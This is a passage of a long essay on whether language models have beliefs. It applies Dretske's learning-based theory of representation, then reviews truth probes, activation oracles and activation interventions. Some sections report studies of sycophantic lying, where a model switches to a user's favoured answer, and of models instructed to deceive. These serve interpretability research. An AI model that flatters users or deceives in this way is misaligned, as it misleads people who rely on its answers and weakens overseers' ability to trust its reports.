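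Dretske used this distinction to show how meaning can help explain behaviour. He took behaviour to be the whole process in which an internal state causes a movement, rather than the movement alone. If an experimenter pushes the rat's paw down on the bar, the paw moves but the rat has not pressed the bar. When the rat does press it, physiology explains how the light produced C and how C moved the paw, but the rat's training explains why C leads to pressing rather than to scratching or nothing. During training, C indicated the light, and pressing the bar while the light was on brought food. So what C indicated helps to explain the rat's behaviour, even though every step in the process is physiological.

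He thought the same was true of people. In one of his examples, a duke stands up because the queen has entered the room. Her entrance triggers the process by causing him to believe that she has come in, but it does not explain why this belief makes him stand. Dretske held that when we ask for someone's reasons we are always looking for a structuring cause.

Ludwig objects that this does not rule out a physiological explanation, because a physiologist could also describe how the link between C and M formed. That is true, but an account of only the events inside the rat would be incomplete. Lockery and Stich point out that circuitry alone cannot explain why one rat presses the bar when the light goes on and its identical twin does not. The explanation has to include the fact that the light was paired with food in the first rat's box.

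### Why a thermostat has no beliefs

The thermostat's strip has the function of indicating the temperature, and it controls the heater because of what it indicates. The thermostat seems to match the rat in these respects, but an engineer set up this control, whereas the rat acquired its own through learning. The engineer knew what the strip indicated and wanted the heater to come on in the cold, so her belief and desire explain the wiring. The thermostat represents the temperature only because she gave it that function.

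Dretske had a more general reason for leaving the engineer out, which he explained by comparing a theory of thought to a recipe. *Robot Intentionality III*, a page of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes the comparison. A recipe for candy cannot list candy as an ingredient, because anyone who followed it would still not know how to make candy. A recipe for thought likewise cannot include anybody's attitudes towards the system, whether its designer's or those of someone who finds it useful to treat the system as a thinker. This directly contradicts Dennett's view that the success of the intentional stance makes something a believer.

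Evolution has no beliefs, so it could presumably give functions to the states behind an animal's innate reflexes without the account explaining belief in terms of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske allowed in 1988 that a state could have content without learning, but he still required learning for the kind of content that explains behaviour. A newborn animal might therefore represent a touch on its skin and pull away, without pulling away because of what it represents.

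A programmer who writes a rule that makes a chatbot apologise whenever a customer types "refund" is in the engineer's position. Nobody writes a language model's states this way, because training sets its weights. Whether that training counts as recruitment is a separate question.

### Wanting food

The rat example assumes that food strengthens the link between C and M. A flash of blue light might not have done so. Dretske uses this fact about the rat to explain desire. As Ludwig describes the theory, a pure desire for an outcome R is a tendency for an indicator to come to cause a movement if that movement produces R when the indicator is present. The rat wants food because food shapes its behaviour in this way.

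The desire is for food, not for pressing the bar, because food reinforced the behavior. If the experimenter disconnected the bar and delivered food when the rat pulled a chain, a rat that wanted food would tend to learn to pull the chain. The desire also helps explain why C causes M, since the light alone would not have produced the link if the rat had been indifferent to food.

Desires also matter after learning. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* notes that a trained rat that sees the bar will press it only when hungry. The belief helps cause the movement only when the rat is also in the right motivational state, which is roughly how beliefs and desires work together in people.

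For Dretske, desires determine which outcomes drive learning from reward. Timothy Schroeder later developed this into a complete theory, on which to desire something is to use representations of it to drive such learning. Most philosophers instead explain desire in terms of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the usual view, on which to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. If Janet wants a mango, for example, she is disposed to look in the fridge or go to the shop.

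The two approaches usually agree about rats and people, but not always. On a theory like Schroeder's, a creature that couldn't move or feel anything could still have desires, provided it could represent outcomes and learn from them in the right way. The Stanford entry admits that this is likely to seem outlandish. Conversely, suppose a drug stopped the trained rat from learning anything new, but it still pressed the bar whenever it was hungry and the light was on. It would be odd to say that the rat no longer wanted food, but it would have lost the tendency that Dretske identifies with a pure desire. He could reply that the habit still exists because of a desire the rat used to have, but that is not quite the same as having the desire now.

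### The light, the switch or the food

It is not obvious that Dretske's account determines what C represents, as it is meant to. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, considers how the rat's box is wired. The experimenter closes one switch to turn on the light and another to connect the bar to the food dispenser. During training, C therefore indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, that the laboratory has electricity, and that pressing the bar will produce food. Dretske answers that C represents whichever of these explains why C came to cause pressing. This plausibly excludes the electricity supply, but it doesn't settle whether C represents the light or the availability of food, and Stich had no idea how to choose between them.

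One of Dretske's own examples raises a similar problem. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and birds that have eaten a few learn to avoid them. The birds also avoid viceroys, which look like monarchs but taste fine. A bird that avoids a viceroy is wrong if its state represents monarchs, but right if the state represents monarchs or viceroys. Lockery and Stich argue that Dretske's answer implies that the state represents only foul-tasting monarchs, since the foul taste taught the bird to avoid them. By the same reasoning, if the rat only sometimes got food when it pressed in the light, C would represent only the flashes that came with food. The rat can't tell these flashes from the others, so this seems a strange thing for it to believe.

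Dretske had a partial solution in earlier work. If an animal can learn new ways of detecting the same thing, such as recognising a butterfly first by its wings and later by its smell, then its state is more plausibly about the butterfly than about either signal, because the butterfly is what the signals have in common. Barry Loewer objected that the state might represent just the finite list of signals the animal learns to use before it dies. Even if the solution works, it only helps to choose between a thing and the signals that reveal it. It doesn't tell us whether the bird's state is about monarchs in general or only the nasty ones.

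### One belief and many effects

Ludwig has two further objections, which would apply even if it were clear what C represents. The first begins with a man who believes that another person has insulted him. He may do nothing if he is timid, or return the insult, throw a punch or plot revenge if he is hot-tempered. What the belief makes him do depends on his other beliefs and desires, and the same belief may lead him to do something else next week.

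The man who believes there is a beer in the fridge might walk to the kitchen, offer the beer to a guest or decide not to buy any more. The rat's belief is much simpler, because learning has linked it to one movement. This difference is a problem for Dretske, since the fact that learning recruited C to cause M explains only why C causes M. If the man's belief acquired its content by coming to cause one of his possible actions, its content does not explain the others.

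Ludwig considers the natural reply that learning recruits a state for a role rather than a single movement. C would then produce different movements depending on what else the animal believed and wanted. Ludwig doubts that anything could do this recruiting. Food strengthens whatever link precedes it, and it acts on the animal through its senses in the same way no matter what C indicates. He finds it puzzling how such a process could give C a role that fits its particular content.

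This seems right about simple reinforcement, but an animal's training can be more varied than the rat's. In the light, for example, the bar might give food when the box is quiet and a shock when a tone is sounding, and a lever might give water. Over many trials, rewards and punishments might shape what C does in combination with hunger, thirst and the tone. The result would be closer to a role than to a reflex. But such training would still not explain how a belief guides action in a situation quite unlike any in training, as people's beliefs do all the time. A defender of Dretske therefore has to explain how learning in some situations produces a state that an animal can use in others, and the bar-pressing example does not show how.

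### A function that arrives too late

Ludwig also objects that C's content arises too late to explain why C causes M, which is what Dretske wanted it to explain. C first indicates the light, and learning then links C to M. C has the function of indicating the light, and so represents something, only once that link exists.

The problem also appears if one puts Dretske's definition into the explanation. "C causes M because C represents that the light is on" becomes, roughly:

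C causes M because C causes some movement because C indicated that the light was on.

This does not explain what it should. Ludwig argues that whatever explains why C causes M must also explain why C causes some movement, since pressing the bar is a movement. The proposed explanation would then have to be that C causes some movement because C's past indication explains why it does. But if the past indication explains this, the past indication is the whole explanation, and the fact that it explains this adds nothing.

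Dretske could avoid this by saying that a state represents the light just by having indicated it in the past. Then almost everything would be a representation, because nearly anything that lasts for a while has indicated something. Requiring that learning recruit the state rules out beliefs in tree rings, but it also means that the state acquires its content too late.

Dretske replied, in a comment on an earlier version of Ludwig's paper, that mentioning a belief's content directs attention to the real cause of the behaviour. When we say that the rat pressed because it believed the light was on, we draw attention to the fact that C used to indicate the light. Ludwig finds this implausible and asks why we do not just mention the past indication. One answer is that we seldom know the details of anyone's learning, and attributing a belief conveys the important part briefly. But the reply gives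 up Dretske's claim that the content of a belief must be a cause of behaviour, and makes it only a guide to the cause. This may matter less to someone who wants to know whether a machine has beliefs, because the original claim and the weaker one both require the same history of learning.

### A duplicate with no history

Whether a history is necessary at all is more controversial. Ludwig argues that if we were convinced someone had existed for exactly five minutes, we would still be perfectly comfortable explaining what he did by his reasons, although he had no past in which learning could have recruited his states. Ludwig also doubts that people who ask for reasons are normally asking about the distant past.

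Philosophers usually discuss a more colourful version from Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a living person. If the original believes there is beer in the fridge, Swampman will walk to the fridge and open it. On Dretske's account, nothing inside Swampman has the function of indicating beer, so he doesn't believe there is any, a conclusion many people find incredible.

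Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, makes the case for accepting that Swampman has no beliefs. Theories like Dretske's are attempts to discover what representation is, not how we use the word, so our intuitions about a freak accident may not be worth much. We can safely assume that whatever looks and quacks like a duck is a duck only because accidents like Swampman don't happen. Lalor also imagines a man having a heart attack at the moment his duplicate appears. The man's heart is failing to do what it is supposed to do. The duplicate's heart is in the same physical state, but nothing in its past gives it the function of pumping blood, so on this view nothing is wrong with it. Likewise, there is no standard by which a state of the duplicate's brain could be true or false.

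Ludwig thinks this is backwards. We can easily make sense of a person without the right history and explain his actions by his reasons, which Ludwig takes as some evidence that the history is not necessary.

Lalor takes a middle position. Suppose the duplicate appears just as the original is about to shoo away a fly. A moment later both begin to wave a hand, but the duplicate will keep waving only if there is a fly near it too. Once its eyes are following the fly, Lalor argues, the states that control its hand are about the fly, because their match with its surroundings helps keep the behaviour going. If so, Swampman would lack beliefs for only a moment. Lalor's requirement is much weaker than Dretske's, and would allow beliefs that no learning had shaped.

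A copy of a trained program has its structure because of the original's training, so its history explains its behaviour much as the original's does. Copying a program onto another computer therefore does not create a Swampman. The equivalent of Swampman would be a file of randomly generated numbers that happened to match the trained program exactly. Anyone who thinks such a file would give a machine the same beliefs should treat training history as evidence about what the machine's states represent, not as part of what makes them beliefs.

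### What an investigator would have to establish

To show that a trained system has a certain belief or desire by Dretske's standards, an investigator would need evidence for the following claims.

1. During training, some internal state occurred only, or almost only, when the condition in question held.
2. That state now helps to control what the system does. If the belief is supposed to be like a person's, it should do so in different ways as the system's other states vary.
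3. Training gave the state this control because it indicated the condition, and would not have done so if the two had been unrelated.
4. The condition explains this better than anything that accompanied it in training, as the switches accompanied the rat's light.
5. In the case of a desire, a particular outcome reinforced the system's behaviour, and the system would tend to learn a different action if that action began to produce the outcome instead.

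## What probes can show about belief

On Dretske's account, a belief starts out as an internal state that occurs only when some condition holds. Such a state is hard to find in a language model because each layer produces thousands of unlabeled activations for every token. Researchers usually look for one with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations.

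The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's own list of coefficients and b is the constant. A logistic function then turns the score into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a layer had only two activations and a statement produced h = (2, 1). If a probe trained to detect truth had w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5, the score would be (1 × 2) + (−0.5 × 1) − 0.5 = 1.0, and the probe would rate the statement as about 73% likely to be true.

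To train such a probe, researchers run the model on many statements labelled true or false, record the activations at one layer, and adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. They usually record the activations at the last token, because attention can carry information from the whole sentence to that point. They then test the probe on new statements. The vector w gives a direction in activation space, called a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

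A truth direction would make belief easier to study. Chalmers points out that standard probing needs a separate probe for each proposition, such as one for Paris being the capital of France and another for Paris being on the Seine. A truth probe would need training only once. The experimenter would then enter a sentence, and the probe's score would indicate whether the model marked the proposition it expresses as true.

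### What a good score is evidence of

Goldstein and Levinstein connect probing with Dretske's idea of information. Their main example is a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello that didn't describe the rules or the board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty using only the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. The activations must therefore have carried information about the board, at least if we relax Dretske's demand for certainty.

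However, a powerful probe might partly compute the position itself. The activations may also carry the list of moves, and replaying those moves gives the position. A high score could therefore reflect what the probe has learnt to compute rather than what the model has computed.

Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, help to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. The experimenter keeps the activations but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. For example, she might toss a coin for each city and label every statement about Paris "heads" and every statement about Lyon "tails". The model cannot have learnt these labels, so if the probe predicts them for new statements about the same cities, it must have memorised them during its own training. Selectivity, a measure listed in Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is the probe's accuracy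 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on truth and 55% on the coin tosses has probably found something the model computed. If it scores 95% and 90%, it can memorise almost any labels for cities, and its accuracy on truth is much weaker evidence of that.

Another check is to train a classifier to predict truth from the words of a statement alone, without the model's activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that such a classifier did little better than guessing on most of the true-or-false datasets in a well-known study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. A probe that does well on these datasets is therefore using more than their wording, most likely facts the model learnt in training.

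Passing both checks would still not show that the model does anything with the information. A layer may carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out. For this reason Jacqueline Harding asks for more than a good probe before we speak of representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria:

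1. The activations carry information about the property.
2. The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This suggestion explains the error only if the activations can represent a noun as a verb and the model relies on those activations when it judges the sentence. A probe for parts of speech could show that the activations for "waltzes" resemble those for verbs, but not that this caused the error.

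Harding's second criterion resembles Fodor's demand for causal powers, and her third resembles Dretske's demand that a representation be able to go wrong. She offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, and they apply to what parts of a system represent, which falls short of establishing what the system believes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that the criteria make representation relative to a task, so the same activations might represent a property during one task but not another. This matters because a belief should be available for any task it bears on. The paper also drops the third criterion, because the mere possibility of error does not explain anything the system does. A follower of Dretske would presumably reply that the criterion is meant to settle what a state means, which has to come before using the state to explain anything.

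### The search for a truth direction

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell started one line of this research with *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. These probes did better than the model's own predictions, although their scores also correlated with sentence length and word frequency, as Schouten, Bloem and colleagues note in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024).

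Collin Burns and colleagues developed a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. If p⁺ is the probe's probability for a statement and p⁻ its probability for the negation, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over many pairs:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Suppose the probe gives a probability of 0.9 to "Paris is the capital of France" and 0.2 to "Paris is not the capital of France". The first term is (0.9 + 0.2 − 1)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both would make the first term zero but the second 0.25, so the method favours probes that give one statement a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

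The formula does not distinguish the true member of a pair from the false one. If the probe swapped its two answers about Paris, the total would still be 0.05. Many features other than truth also reverse when one negates a sentence. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that for any probe of this kind, there is an arbitrary probe that scores just as well on the formula. They also found that the method failed to reveal a model's knowledge when another feature stood out more than truth.

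Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested both kinds of probe on negated sentences. Azaria and Mitchell's data had included statements like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, adding negations reduced the accuracy of their probes from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recall in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, this happened even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences, so they had not found a general mark of truth.

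Marks and Tegmark responded by using simple, uncontroversial statements in positive and negated forms. Their preferred probe takes the average activations for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones. For example, if the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), the difference would be (2, −1), which points in the same direction as w in the earlier example. This probe generalised between datasets better than the others they tried.

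Some of the transfers still failed badly. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that probes trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones were 7% accurate in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 55% accurate in the 70-billion version. A classifier given only the words scored 0%, presumably because it had learnt that such statements are true when the first number is big, the reverse of what holds for "smaller than". The probe on the smaller model did almost as badly, while the one on the larger model avoided this mistake but barely beat guessing.

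Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation in 2024. They found two relevant directions in activation space. Along one of them, true statements separate from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. Along the other, affirmative statements separate in the same way but negated statements are reversed. With made-up positions of 1 and −1, four statements about Paris would look like this:

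| Statement | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Training on only the first two statements gives a probe no basis for choosing between the two directions. A probe that adds the directions together classifies both statements correctly but cannot tell the negated ones apart. A probe trained on all four statements can learn to use only the general direction. The failures on negation therefore do not show that a model lacks a general mark of truth, because the training data may have made that mark impossible to isolate.

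### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein concluded from the early failures that researchers needed a clearer idea of what they were looking for. They propose that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and that the model uses it as a belief should be used. The evidence for these four requirements varies a good deal.

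Accuracy means that the probe's readings should mostly be right about matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We would start by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining, but we would not assume the same about monetary policy. If a model's supposed beliefs were mostly false even about easy matters, they could not help explain why it performs so well.

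There is strong evidence that probes are accurate on simple facts. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one. Probes on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 were almost perfect on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and on pairs of such facts joined by "and".

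Probes did worse when the model had to work something out. On statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country, a probe trained on that task scored 0.82. On sums with three operations, the score was only 0.59 with one form of prompt. These results do not count against the model having beliefs about Paris, and they may not count against it having beliefs about the sums either. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions, and a model that has not worked out a sum has no belief about the result for a probe to find. The information could also be there in a form that a linear probe misses.

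Coherence requires the readings to fit together. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rephrasing a sentence should not change the reading. The readings should also obey the laws of probability. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, point out that the probability of rain must equal the probability that it is warm and rainy plus the probability that it is cold and rainy. If a probe gave 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 for these, the readings would be incoherent, because the last two add up to 0.7. They measure incoherence by how far the numbers would have to move to become consistent, and they show that the first term of Burns's formula is a special case of this measure. A high score could mean that the model has no beliefs about the matter, or just that the probes missed them.

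How well probes handle negation depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes systematically called true statements false. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both affirmative and negated statements well. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and after that the general direction accounted for more. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe one stage of the processing, and the later layers seem to fit the idea of a general truth direction better.

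Schouten and colleagues tested a different kind of coherence, whether a probe's reading responds to relevant context and ignores irrelevant text. One of their examples is the statement that some children in a picture are wet. Its probability should rise if the prompt has already said that the children are playing in water, but stay the same after an unrelated sentence or random characters. Suppose a probe gives 0.5 with no context, 0.9 after the sentence about water and 0.6 after an unrelated sentence. The unrelated sentence has moved the reading by 0.1, a quarter of the 0.4 change after the relevant one. In four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the probes generally responded to relevant context, but irrelevant text often changed their readings too.

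People's confidence can also shift for irrelevant reasons, so a few such errors would not rule out belief. But they make it risky to treat one reading as the model's opinion. An experimenter should at least repeat the reading with different irrelevant text before the sentence and see how much the result varies.

Uniformity is the most disputed of the four requirements. It requires that the same representation, read in the same way, work for every subject, including cities, numbers and animals. Herrmann and Levinstein regard Marks and Tegmark's findings as weak evidence against uniformity, because the directions for positive and negated statements about cities differed. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take the same study to support it, because the probes worked across several datasets.

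*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test, which used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but such probes detected two kinds of lie barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

One failure involved sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. This label is debatable, because an expert's opinion is evidence and the model's belief may have changed. If so, a truth probe should not flag the new answer as false. The failure could therefore mean either that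 the probe missed the model's belief or that the belief changed.

Later training seems to be part of the cause. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on the sycophancy test in versions of the model that had only been pretrained, but 0.62 after the model was trained as a chat assistant. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has both general and specific truth directions, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of them. This seems plausible, but the combined probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test, and they warn that it could still miss a new kind.

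The truth direction can also depend on whether the model is asked to judge the statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction they found was almost at right angles to the one for the bare statement. Differently worded instructions gave very similar directions. Perhaps a model is in a different state when it judges a sentence than when it merely reads it. If so, the probe trained on judgements may be the better guide to belief, since someone can read a sentence without forming a view of it.

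Truth probes currently generalise well across subjects when the statements are short and factual. They are less reliable when problems take several steps, when instructions change, or when answers are meant to please someone. The sycophancy test involved only a single exchange. If one user's stated opinion can make a probe fail there, it would be unwise to rely on that probe throughout a long conversation in which the user and the model influence each other.

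A model that fails the uniformity requirement may still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the requirement is pragmatic and that a model could track truth in different ways for different subjects. Neither Fodor nor Dretske requires all of a thinker's beliefs to share a format. For a realist, a lack of uniformity makes beliefs harder to find, because researchers who locate them for one subject can't expect to find them in the same place for another.

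Probes cannot test the requirement that a model use what it believes. If the model believes that umbrellas keep people dry, that belief should help determine what it recommends on a rainy day. The only direct way to check is to alter the supposed belief and see whether the recommendation changes. Ying and colleagues altered activations along their truth directions, with small and mixed effects. Friedman and Duede find no consensus on whether language models have beliefs.

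### What else the direction could represent

Even a probe that met the first three requirements might be detecting something other than truth. Researchers have to train and test it on statements whose truth is settled, and such statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to check online and accepted by scientists. A state that represented "most people believe this" would give nearly the same readings as one that represented "this is true", and it would also reverse under negation. Dretske faced the same problem with the rat, whose internal state indicated both the light and the switch that turned it on.

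Popular misconceptions can help test whether a probe detects a model's beliefs or common opinion, but the results can be ambiguous. Suppose a probe rates "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" as true. The probe might be detecting common opinion, or the model might share the misconception. Deciding between these requires knowing what the model believes about the wall, which is what the probe was meant to measure. Other evidence could help. If the model consistently relied on the correct fact when it planned or explained things, that would suggest the probe was detecting common opinion.

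A direction might also represent how likely people are to write a sentence. Negated statements are some evidence against this, because good probes in the middle layers classify sentences such as "Paris is not in Japan" as true even though few people write them. But Xianxuan Long and colleagues found in 2025 that when researchers explicitly told models to deceive, the probes' outputs matched the answer the model had been told to give rather than the facts.

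Ying and colleagues tried to separate the literal truth of a statement from what a user expects. They put true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Since false statements follow this instruction, the researchers labeled the true ones as lies. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked compliance with the user's request would score close to 1. The actual score was about 0.55, which fits neither explanation.

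Another possibility is that the direction marks what is true according to someone. Ying and colleagues included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" among their true statements, and their probes transferred well between fiction and fact. Presumably nobody would infer from this that the model believes Frodo existed. The model may represent that the sentence is true in the story, or the probe may respond to anything that is correct by the standards of the relevant text. Wentao Zhu and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could read both the main character's beliefs and those of an all-knowing observer from a model's activations as it processed a short story. So a model can carry the information that someone believes a proposition without believing it itself.

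Schouten and colleagues describe two ways a model might handle a statement in its prompt. It could assume that whatever the text asserts is true, or it could rely on its own confidence in the statement. If it assumes the text is true, as it might with a story, a high probe score does not show that it believes the statement.

The choice of labels affects probe results even in much simpler cases. In later work on the Othello model, results changed greatly when researchers labelled the squares as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. Friedman and Duede take this as a warning that a probe may reveal the researcher's concepts more than the model's. They also doubt that probes could distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for practical purposes.

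### Asking another model

Activation oracles give an answer in English instead of a probe's single number. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a target model to answer questions about its activations. The experimenter runs the target on some text, records its activations and inserts them into the oracle's prompt at places marked by a dummy symbol, then adds a question such as "Is this statement true?"

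The insertion itself is simple. If v is a recorded list of activations and h is the oracle's own list at the dummy symbol, an early layer of the oracle replaces h with

h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists when one pictures them as arrows. For h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 2), the program stretches v to (0, 5) and adds it, giving (3, 9). The rescaling means that recorded activations have a similar influence whatever their original size.

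The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions the target had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words that came just before or after the recorded activations. In one test, the targets had learnt to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of interpreting activations.

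Another test comes closer to measuring belief. The researchers taught target models invented biographies of 100 people, then gave each target only a name, such as Maria Silva, and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food or sport. With three publicly available models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, against about 5% for a copy with no oracle training. With Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle was right 35% of the time. The oracles had not seen the biographies, so they could beat guesswork only by extracting something from the targets' activations. The targets' own knowledge was patchy, since they answered open questions about these people correctly more than 80% of the time but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

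Oracles overcome one limitation of probes, since a single oracle can answer questions about any number of propositions. But they introduce a new risk, because an oracle can answer from its own knowledge instead of from what it reads in the target. If asked what the target takes the capital of France to be, it could answer "Paris" after reading only that the text mentioned France.

This danger is real, at least for the methods from which oracles developed. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested a reading model that was similar to an oracle but more narrowly trained, using questions such as which currency a country uses. With the target's activations, it was right 64% of the time. An ordinary copy given the original text and no activations did equally well. The reading model was also trained on facts about invented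 people that the target had never learnt. If its answers had reflected only what was in the target, it would have got none of these right. Instead it gave the invented answers between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. These answers over-attributed knowledge to the target, because only the reading model had been trained on the facts.

The newer oracles' success with the invented biographies shows that they can sometimes do better than this, but it remains hard to tell when they have. An oracle may reconstruct the target's text from the activations and then answer from that text, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that reading activations may have an advantage when the information is absent from the transcript, such as a secret trained into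 the target. Most of what people want to know about a model's beliefs concerns ordinary facts, which the oracle probably knows too.

Wrong answers are common too. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and they found that the oracles often answered when they had little evidence. An oracle can also miss a concept that is present in the target's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that failed to report particular concepts after further training, and it distinguishes whether a concept is present from whether the oracle can put it into words. So if an oracle finds no sign that the target represents Paris as the capital, that is weak evidence that the target doesn't.

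The rival interpretations of truth probes also apply to oracles. The training questions about truth used labeled statements whose truth was settled, so an oracle could learn to answer "yes" to whatever is widely believed. Asking it directly whether the target model believes a statement would not help much, because nobody has a set of known machine beliefs to use in teaching it the difference between believing, supposing and pretending.

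A better test would use facts on which the two models differ, as Li and colleagues suggest. An experimenter could train the target, but not the oracle, on documents in which the French capital has moved to Lyon. She would then record the target's activations on a prompt about France that mentions neither city. If the oracle, given these activations, answered "Lyon" much more often than it did with activations from an untrained target, the information must have come from the activations. She would have to change the activations to find out whether the target's own answers depend on that information.

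## What interventions can show about causal role

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, researchers intervene by changing activations or weights directly and checking whether the output changes. The truth probe with two activations can be extended to show how a state can be easy to read yet have no effect on the output.

That probe, with w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5, gave the activations h = (2, 1) a score of 1.0, or a probability of 73%. An experimenter can push the activations towards falsehood by subtracting 1.6 times w:

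h′ = (2, 1) − 1.6 × (1, −0.5) = (0.4, 1.8)

The score is now 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1.0, and the probability is about 27%. Whether the model's answer changes depends on how later layers use the two numbers. One layer might read along the direction (0.5, 1), which means that it multiplies the activations by 0.5 and 1 and adds the results. Its total is (0.5 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 2.0 before the change and (0.5 × 0.4) + (1 × 1.8) = 2.0 after it. A layer that reads along (1, 0) gets 2.0 before and 0.4 after, so only this second layer uses what the probe found. If every later layer read along (0.5, 1), the probe would be just as accurate, but the experimenter's change would never affect the answer.

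Real layers are more complicated, but a preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) points the same way. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour. (A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers associate with some concept.)

Researchers can steer a model by pushing its activations along a direction, or ablate a direction by removing the activations' component along it. They can also patch activations by replacing some of them with those the model computed for a different input.

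A failed intervention is hard to interpret. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers could predict fairly well, from an agent's activations near the end of its written reasoning, how settled it was on one action. They then steered the activations along a direction associated with a particular action. The agent switched to that action 3.6% of the time, exactly as often as when they added a random direction of the same size. The direction may have had no causal role, but the researchers had no direction that they knew would work on this model, so they may instead have steered in the wrong place. Skipping part of a layer changed the action up to 29% of the time, but this is weak evidence about any particular state because damage to a network can change its output in many ways.

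### The board inside a list of moves

Kenneth Li and colleagues' 2023 Othello study is the classic example of an intervention that worked. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change owner. A move is legal only if it traps at least one disc, so working out the legal moves requires knowing who owns each disc, which keeps changing during the game.

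The model nearly always predicted a legal move, and Goldstein and Levinstein point out that there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all from its lists of moves. It still did so when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and tested the model on games that opened that way. The probes that recovered the board with an error rate of 1.7% were small neural networks.

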